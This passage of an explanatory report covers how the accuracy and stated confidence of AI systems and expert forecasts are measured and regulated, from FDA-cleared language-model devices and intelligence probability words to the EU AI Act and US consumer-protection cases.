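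A device's performance can deteriorate after review if patients or record-keeping change, so the FDA's draft encourages makers to monitor it after sale. The Disease X program runs for a month at each new hospital before full use, then recalculates its performance every six months and alerts the maker if the result is out of range. A monitoring plan of this kind is generally optional for devices using the 510(k) route.

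### Devices built on language models

By June 2026, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices. The Congressional Research Service wrote that month that none of them appeared to use generative AI. Two weeks later, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app, which the company described as the first cleared medical software that uses language models to talk to patients. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the clearance dates from December 23, 2025.

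The FDA has cleared an app containing a language model, but the model doesn't make the medical decision. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The law firm Steptoe's article *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles this conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* similarly reports that the FDA's decision summary describes separate services for conversation and dosing.

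This helps explain why the trade publication MedTech Dive could still write in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Whether UpDoc counts as the first depends on whether one considers the whole product or only the part that performs the medical function.

The clearance rests on equivalence to existing dose calculators. The dosing algorithm is straightforward to test because the doctor's plan gives one correct dose for each set of inputs. This testing doesn't measure how well a language model can diagnose a disease or estimate its own chance of error. The conversation can still affect the dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. A useful criterion for the conversation would be the share of spoken readings that the app records correctly, tested separately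 for patients with different accents, with a limit on large errors like the one for glucose meters.

Another company, RecovryAI, received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026 for a generative AI application that patients use directly. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't authorize the product's sale. Some hospital software built on language models may not count as a medical device. In that case, other laws govern its accuracy claims, as in a Texas settlement over a tool that summarizes patient records.

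The FDA has begun to consider how it would test a model that does make medical judgments. On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), describes a proposed "competency assessment" loosely modeled on the training of doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, and a clinical study would then confirm the results.

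A general-purpose model may answer far more kinds of questions than any one trial could cover, which gives the comparison with doctors some appeal. But an exam score is an average, so a high one wouldn't show whether the model's errors are concentrated in rare diseases or in patients who describe their symptoms unusually. A benchmark also needs a reference truth, which is harder to establish for open-ended advice than for a retina that specialists can photograph again with better equipment. Comments on the paper closed on October 19, and Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

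## Intelligence and climate reports: fixed meanings for words of probability

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often have to judge the chance of events for which no trial or long record exists, such as a coup or the collapse of an ocean current. They usually report the result in words, which readers may interpret differently than the writers intended. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951, after his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase meant anything from 20% to 80%.

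### Two official tables

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, fixed the meanings of probability words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst who expresses a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
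| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A report that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines it as follows.

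| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The same word can therefore mean different things in the two kinds of report. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report.

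The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Suppose 95 of 100 events that experts called "likely" happen. By ODNI's table, the experts were underconfident, because at most about 80 should have happened. By the IPCC's table, their judgments were consistent with the results. Like the Jeffreys test for bank models, a test based on the IPCC's definition of "likely" can detect errors in only one direction. However, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, when they have enough information.

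### Likely, but with low confidence

Both institutions use "confidence" to describe the basis for a judgment rather than its probability. For ODNI, an analyst's confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. IPCC authors rate confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", according to how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Confidence in this sense is closer to assurance than to a confidence score, although it applies to a single finding rather than to a whole system.

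For example, an analyst might put the chance of an early election at 70% because 70 of 100 past governments in the same position called one. She might also reach 70% from a single informant who she thinks has an even chance of being well placed. If she puts the chance of an election at 90% if he is well placed and 50% if he isn't, the average is 70%.

The election is "likely" in both cases, but an analyst who has only the informant to go on should have low confidence. If a colleague finds out tomorrow whether the informant is well placed, her estimate will rise to 90% or fall to 50%. One more election would hardly change an estimate based on a hundred. A minister who can wait a day before acting should do so if the estimate depends on the informant, but doesn't need to if it is based on the hundred elections.

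Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst would write that an early election is likely, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one informant. If she wrote "we have low confidence that an early election is likely", a reader could easily conclude that she doesn't expect one.

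An IPCC author in her position would usually leave out the likelihood. Under the guidance, authors assign a likelihood to an event when their confidence is high or very high, and they needn't then state the confidence. But the guidance isn't entirely clear, since it also implies that authors can give a likelihood with lower confidence if they state that confidence. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth report and that the distinctions between them remain unclear.

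A calibration test can't distinguish the analyst's two judgments, because it doesn't measure how strong the evidence behind each 70% was. Testing the confidence levels would require a different check, such as whether analysts revise low-confidence judgments more often and by larger amounts.

US intelligence agencies haven't had an agreed definition of confidence levels. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers, released a 2019 paper that describes years of confusion over them. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low", but they disagreed on the criteria. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate", which makes the level about as informative as a constant score. Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence, and a 2015 rule against combining them didn't end the confusion.

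The paper also points out that the two measures aren't fully independent. An analyst can say with moderate confidence that an invasion will "probably" happen, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" happen, because weak evidence rules out the extreme words. If there is a 20% chance that the informant knows nothing, and the analyst would put the odds at 50% without him, her estimate can't exceed 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, or 90%, however sure he sounds.

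### Scoring 1,514 forecasts

Once a word has a number, analysts can check forecasts against events. ODNI notes that clear wording permits such checks and requires agencies to review their reports against its standards. But its directive doesn't prescribe a calibration test or a pass mark. Mandel and Irwin write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are.

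A Canadian unit is the best-documented exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The finished reports expressed probability only in words, but in internal drafts the analysts also put a number next to each forecast, on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10. An "almost certain" event, for example, might be given a 9 out of 10.

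Two outside experts then determined what had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%. Some forecasts could not be scored.

| Forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecasts in the reports | 2,315 |
| No number, because of words such as "could" or "might" | −372 |
| Outcome ambiguous, usually because the forecast was vague | −381 |
| Made by a team, or with incomplete data | −48 |
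| Scored | 1,514 |

The forecasts were very good. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%, and the AUROC was 0.94. The Brier score breaks down into the same three parts as before:

0.016 (reliability error) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

A forecaster who assigned every event the average rate as its probability would have scored 0.240. The square root of the reliability error is about 0.13, so the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

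Almost all of that error was underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought probable happened more often than they forecast, and improbable ones less often. The gap was larger for difficult questions and for those that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the cause is a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials.

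They also tried to correct the forecasts afterwards, by making each probability f more extreme:

corrected probability = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The best fit was a = 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. The typical gap fell from about 13 points to 4. Mandel and Barnes fitted the formula to the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They advise other agencies against copying it without first studying their own record. Still, the correction suggests that "almost certain" should have meant more than the 90% the unit assigned to it, and that ODNI's range of 95–99% would have been closer.

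Excluding a third of the forecasts is the obvious weakness, because vague forecasts may also be poor ones. When Mandel and Barnes checked this, counting the ambiguous outcomes as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both are still far better than 0.240. But an analyst can always avoid a bad score by writing "could", so a criterion for such forecasts should limit the share that can't be scored, much as a lender should look at a valuation model's hit rate.

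In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes took 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed only in words, translated the words into numbers, and scored them. The forecasts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. So analysts don't need to write down numbers for the method to work, as long as the translation is fixed.

Many IPCC findings can't be tested like this. According to the 2007 report, it is "likely" that sea level was four to six meters higher in the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago. No later event will show whether that is true, and projections for 2100 can't be checked until then. The IPCC's table fixes what the words of probability mean, but there is no reference truth to compare such statements with.

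### What readers understand

A fixed meaning helps only if readers know it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values it could stand for. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. These are the shares whose whole range fell inside the official one:

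| Term | Sentences only | Table available |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 8% |

The measure is strict, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% doesn't count. But even with the table at hand, 27% of readers gave "very likely" a range entirely below 90%.

Other groups in the experiment saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and his colleagues later repeated this comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes the results from almost 11,000 people. In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority read "very likely"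 as around 70%. Printing the numbers in the sentence raised the share of readings consistent with the guidelines from 27% to 40%. Readers who had only a link to the table opened it one time in eight.

Part of the problem may be that the ranges in the IPCC's table overlap. Someone who reads "likely" will reasonably assume that the report would have said "very likely" if the probability were 95%. Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap and that match ordinary usage, such as 60–85% for "likely". When he and his colleagues scored existing answers from Australia and Britain against ranges derived from American readers, consistency rose from 26% to about 40%. The new definitions were closer to how readers already understood the words, and wider ranges are also easier to match, so the increase doesn't reflect better understanding.

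Numbers in the text help with ODNI's table too. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports. They measured how much the range each reader gave a term overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share ten of the 19 points they cover together, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made no substantial difference.

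Not everyone copied the numbers, even when they were printed next to the word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or when its consequences were severe. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) criticize the IPCC's preference for negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability".

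If these results carry over to intelligence reports, readers' interpretations add to the analysts' own caution. An analyst might give a 90% probability to an event that happens 99% of the time and report it as "almost certain", which readers might then take to mean less than 90%.

### Probability words in language models

Language models also use these words, usually without an official table defining them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. Their numbers tended to be higher than people's, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

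They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself by asking it to choose a word for a number and, in a separate query, to turn that word back into a number. If 80 becomes "very likely" and "very likely" becomes 90, the error is ten points. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for a small Llama model. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four models, all small, did worse. Errors of around five points might be tolerable for ODNI's "likely", which spans 25 points, but not for "almost certain", which spans four.

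A model can define a word consistently and still use it badly in its answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine and express their uncertainty in words. The researchers then converted the words into numbers using a table of 115 expressions based on human ratings. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have slightly more confident wording than right ones.

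Duan and colleagues therefore fitted a separate table for each model, choosing the number for each word that best explained which answers were right. The fitted numbers separated right from wrong answers better than other methods that need only one response. This approach resembles the correction of the Canadian forecasts and has a similar limit, because the number for a word depends on the questions used to fit it. If the same model says "likely" just as readily on easier questions, the number for that word should be higher there. The table also doesn't help a reader who hasn't seen it and takes "possible" in the ordinary sense.

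Petridis and colleagues warn that if a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will underestimate the risk. They infer this from comparing the two sets of numbers and didn't test it on people reading a model's answers. But they cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which users overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers. Longer explanations made the users more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

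## What the law now asks of language models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law that applies to language models, and it has no equivalent of ODNI's table of probability words. Its accuracy rules cover the performance of a whole system, not a model's confidence in a single answer, and most of them don't apply yet. In the United States, the main legal risk for companies so far has come from consumer protection law, which punishes misleading claims about accuracy but doesn't require anyone to make accuracy claims.

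### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

The Act regulates AI mainly by its use, and the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices forms a second high-risk group. A general chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, but a program that uses the same language model to rank job applicants usually is. The company that sells the program is the "provider" and the employer who uses it is the "deployer".

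Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act gives no figure. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so it can rise as the technology improves. But if every product on the market is overconfident, a provider can argue that its own overconfident system meets the state of the art.

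According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must also declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. Reporting performance by group would help reveal differences that averages hide, although "where appropriate" leaves the provider some discretion.

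An overall accuracy figure doesn't describe how good a system's confidence scores are. The providers of two programs that extract data from CVs could both declare an accuracy of 94%, even if one program attaches the same score to every result and the other gives low scores to most of its errors.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to addressing individual outputs. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard it when necessary. A confidence score could help them, but the Act doesn't require one. A provider who does display a score arguably takes on an obligation to calibrate it, because a supervisor can't interpret "90%" correctly if outputs with that score are right 70% of the time. This is the best argument for reading a calibration duty into the Act. No court can test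 it until Article 14 applies, and that date has been postponed.

### What is in force and what isn't

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. A few days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

| Duty | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
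|---|---|---|
| Documentation, including evaluation results | General-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Chatbots | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Marking output as AI-generated | Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | In force; the grace period for systems already on sale ended on December 2, 2026 |
| Accuracy, instructions for use, human oversight | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
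| The same | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. So a European who asks a chatbot about a rash today has a right to know that a machine is answering, but the company doesn't have to tell her how often its answers about rashes are right.

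For some products, the postponement may last beyond the set dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without declared accuracy figures. Providers of products built on language models may find this exemption harder to keep, because they often replace the underlying model. That looks like a significant change, though a provider might argue that it is only an update.

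### Documentation for general-purpose models

The duties already in force apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires technical documentation that covers how the company trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation". The company has to give this documentation to regulators on request but doesn't have to publish it.

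The rules are more detailed for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Annex XI requires their developers to describe their evaluation strategies, including criteria, metrics and how they identify the model's limitations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act. A developer could include a calibration plot, and a regulator could reasonably ask why one is missing. But developers choose the metrics, and benchmark scores with no calibration measure seem to meet the wording.

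A second set of documents goes to companies that build products on the model. From December 2027, these companies will have to declare an accuracy level if their product is high-risk. The documents must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the minimum contents in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* are mostly practical, such as the formats of inputs and outputs, and don't include error rates. The maker of the hiring program will have to measure accuracy on CVs itself. It would have to do this even if the documents included error rates, because a general benchmark wouldn't show how well the program reads CVs.

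### Standards without an accuracy part

The Act relies on technical standards to specify what words like "appropriate" require. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the Act and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows a listed standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity". In effect, authorities assume that the company complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A standard could therefore supply the statistic, the test and perhaps the pass mark that Article 15 lacks.

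The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Uncertainty isn't one of them, but Poretschkin and colleagues treat it as a separate risk area in their catalogue, with its own criteria and measures.

The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is one of several possible metrics. For a program designed to estimate the probability of a loan default, calibration is clearly part of accuracy in this sense. This is less clear for a language model designed to answer questions, because a statement such as "90% sure" is an addition to the answer. The passage on accuracy doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty.

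Under the request, the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. Providers therefore choose their own, as they do under the US bank guidance. But the Commission also wants the standards to set out, "where justified", metrics and defined levels for certain kinds of systems. A committee would therefore have the authority to write a calibration test for, say, medical question answering. It would probably have to use an established method, since the Commission's definition of the state of the art doesn't necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage".

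The standards are badly late. They were due by August 31, 2025, and the request for them expires on February 28, 2027. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If the public consultation on a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

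Work on a standard for accuracy is further behind than work on most of the ten areas. In May 2025, Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework" was to cover accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards organization DIN. DIN still lists the 2026 draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract now describes a standard on transparency. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, includes parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. Accuracy became a separate project, Part 4, on August 4, 2026, according to another DIN page. That was almost a year after the deadline for finishing the standard.

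StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content of Part 4 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" that are not specific to any sector. A standard that has to cover both credit scoring and exam grading is unlikely to set a numerical limit. It could still require providers to report calibration whenever their product displays a probability, since that would make sense in any sector.

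The Luxembourg list shows only one finished standard from the ten areas, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's internal procedures, so the first standard Europe has finished in this effort is one for assurance.

### A draft for language systems

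A separate draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers evaluation methods for "accurate natural language processing systems". It was open for comment from September 6 to November 4, 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), a page of the Finnish standards association SFS. The European organizations are considering this international draft in parallel.

The table of contents in DIN's draft *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026) lists tasks from spelling correction to lip reading. The metrics include the share of correct answers, several measures of how closely a generated text matches a reference text, and ratings by human judges. No heading mentions calibration or uncertainty, and question answering takes up about two of more than 100 pages.

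Two of the listed metrics do make use of a model's probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word of an existing text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

N is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) and p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Perplexity is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match how often each word actually comes next. But "the treaty dates from 1848" and "the treaty was signed in 1848" are equally right, and a model can split its probability between the two wordings while giving nearly all of it to the same year. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence in an answer reliably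 indicates whether the answer is right.

The other metric is the detection cost function, which researchers use for tasks such as deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker. It adds up the costs of missed matches and false matches. The draft lists an "actual" and a "minimum" version. In speaker recognition, the actual cost is the cost at the threshold that would be best if the scores were calibrated. The minimum cost is the cost at the threshold that turns out to be best once the results are known. A gap between the two means that the scores are miscalibrated for that decision. So the draft includes, under another name, a recognized calibration check for voices that a committee could adapt to a language model's answers.

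### The proposal to require uncertainty estimates

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) makes the most direct argument for including confidence estimates in the Act. Valdenegro-Toro works on machine learning and Stoykova on law, both at the University of Groningen. They think general-purpose models should give users a confidence estimate with each output, and that these estimates should be mandatory in training and evaluation.

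Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova start from the risk management duty in Article 9. Every general-purpose model will make mistakes, so providers must treat wrong answers as a foreseeable risk. A confidence estimate for each output can help identify which answers are likely to be wrong, whereas an accuracy figure shows only how many are. A provider could set a confidence threshold and log outputs that fall below it, have a person review them, or let the model decline to answer. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova connect these uses to the articles on record-keeping, transparency, oversight and accuracy. They also want providers to report calibration plots in the technical documentation.

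In the methods they describe, several versions of a model make the same prediction. An "ensemble" is typically five models trained separately on the same data. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model 10 to 50 times while randomly switching off parts of it. The average of the predictions is the answer, and their variance is the measure of uncertainty:

average = (1/M) × Σ predictionᵢ

variance = (1/M) × Σ (predictionᵢ − average)²

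Suppose five models give an applicant a 90%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% chance of repaying a loan. The average is 70% and the variance is 0.052. Only the average is a probability that a lender can check against actual repayments, although the variance may be useful for finding the cases on which the models disagree. If all five models learned the same mistake from the same data, they will agree on a wrong answer and the variance will be close to zero.

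Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova accept that there are no guarantees, since a model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence, particularly when the input differs from its training data. This weakens the case for a mandate, because a supervisor most needs a warning when the input is unfamiliar. They also describe the ideal as 100% confidence for every correct prediction and 0% for every incorrect one. This is a much higher standard than calibration, because it also requires perfect discrimination between correct and incorrect predictions.

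A provider could easily satisfy a bare duty to provide an estimate by attaching the model's average accuracy to every answer. To be useful, the mandate would have to specify tests of both calibration and discrimination, on questions like those users ask. Regulators could start by asking for the calibration plots under the present documentation rules.

Their 2024 premise that general-purpose systems don't give confidence estimates is also out of date. Today's language models output a probability when asked, and the studies of probability words described above depended on this. Evidence that these probabilities are reliable is still missing.

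### Would the extra computation make a model "systemic"?

The "dilemma" in their title concerns computation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers of such models have additional duties, including adversarial testing. If uncertainty estimation adds computation, a developer who uses it to make a model safer could push the model over this threshold, and might therefore decide against using it.

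The threshold counts only computation for training, so the effect depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Extra training computation | Models that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 400% | Those that needed between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations |
| Single network with built-in uncertainty | About 10%, if all of it falls on training | Those between 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
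| Several answers from one finished model | None | None |

The first row assumes that regulators would add up the training of all five models, which the Act doesn't settle. Even if they did, the worry would apply only to a limited range of models. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova focus on models like GPT-4, which they say already count as systemic, so the combined total wouldn't change their status.

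Developers have also moved away from the expensive methods. Training a large language model five times would cost too much regardless of the law. Most current methods start from a finished model and involve prompting it for a probability, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or training a small classifier on its internal state, as Alves and Vermeersch did. The classifier needs negligible training compared with the language model.

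The Act also gives a developer near the threshold two arguments, though neither is certain to succeed. First, a recital defines the relevant computation by activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities, and training a model to report its uncertainty arguably isn't such an activity. Second, the threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it can still try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova raise the possibility of explicitly excluding computation used for uncertainty training, which would be a simple way to remove the doubt.

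Their concern about energy is more convincing. Generating ten answers to estimate the confidence of one uses roughly ten times as much energy per question. A hospital may accept that for a question about drug interactions, but few people would for a dinner recipe. This is a reason to tie any requirement to high-risk uses rather than to the model itself.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

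In the United States, the clearest demands about language models' error rates have come from consumer protection cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000.

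After an investigation, the Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, contrary to the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine or a ruling on who was right, and the state didn't publish a hallucination rate of its own.

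The advertised figure would be very hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes a summary, that is 25,000 hours of work. A company could use software instead, but any errors the software missed would lower the measured rate. If it caught only half of them, the measured rate would be half the true one. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". A wrong drug dose surely does, but a wrong date for an old operation might not.

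The settlement binds Pieces for five years. If the company advertises a metric for its generative AI products, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor assess the product and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses and the product's limitations, including the risks to patients from inaccurate output.

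Texas required Pieces to disclose two of the six parts of a criterion, the event and the statistic. A sufficiently detailed description of the method should also reveal the reference truth and the population. The state set no pass mark, so a rate of 1% would be acceptable as long as Pieces advertised it as 1%. A hospital could then compare that figure with another vendor's if both vendors defined "severe" the same way, but nobody requires them to.

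### Workado and the 98% detector

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general content, little better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing.

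The population was therefore the main problem. A tool can be highly accurate on academic abstracts and useless on blog posts, and stating "98%" without naming the population encourages the buyer to assume the figure applies to her own texts.

The difference matters to anyone who might act on a result. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written, with a tool that is equally accurate on human and AI writing.

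| Accuracy | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 72% |
| 53% | 26 or 27 | 446 or 447 | 6% |

In the second row, a flagged essay is hardly more likely to be AI-written than one picked at random. Even in the first row, more than a quarter of the accusations would be false, for the same reason that many positive medical tests are wrong when a disease is rare.

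The FTC's order, final since August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims aren't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. Workado must keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order doesn't prescribe a sample size, a test set or a minimum accuracy. The evidence required depends on the claim, so "98% on academic abstracts" needs a test on academic abstracts, and "98% accurate" needs a much broader one.

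A company needs evidence for a claim about its product's performance even if the claim contains no number. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An FTC order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000.

The same principle should apply to confidence scores. If a vendor advertises that its model is "right 90% of the time when it says 90%", that is a factual claim about performance, and the vendor needs evidence for it. If the vendor makes no such claim and the model writes "I'm 90% sure" in an answer, it is much less clear that the statement counts as advertising.

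### Courts, warnings and newer rules

Courts have so far decided cases about wrong answers without asking for an error rate. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova mention Air Canada, which had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal didn't discuss how often the chatbot was right, and one wrong answer was enough because a customer had reasonably relied on it.

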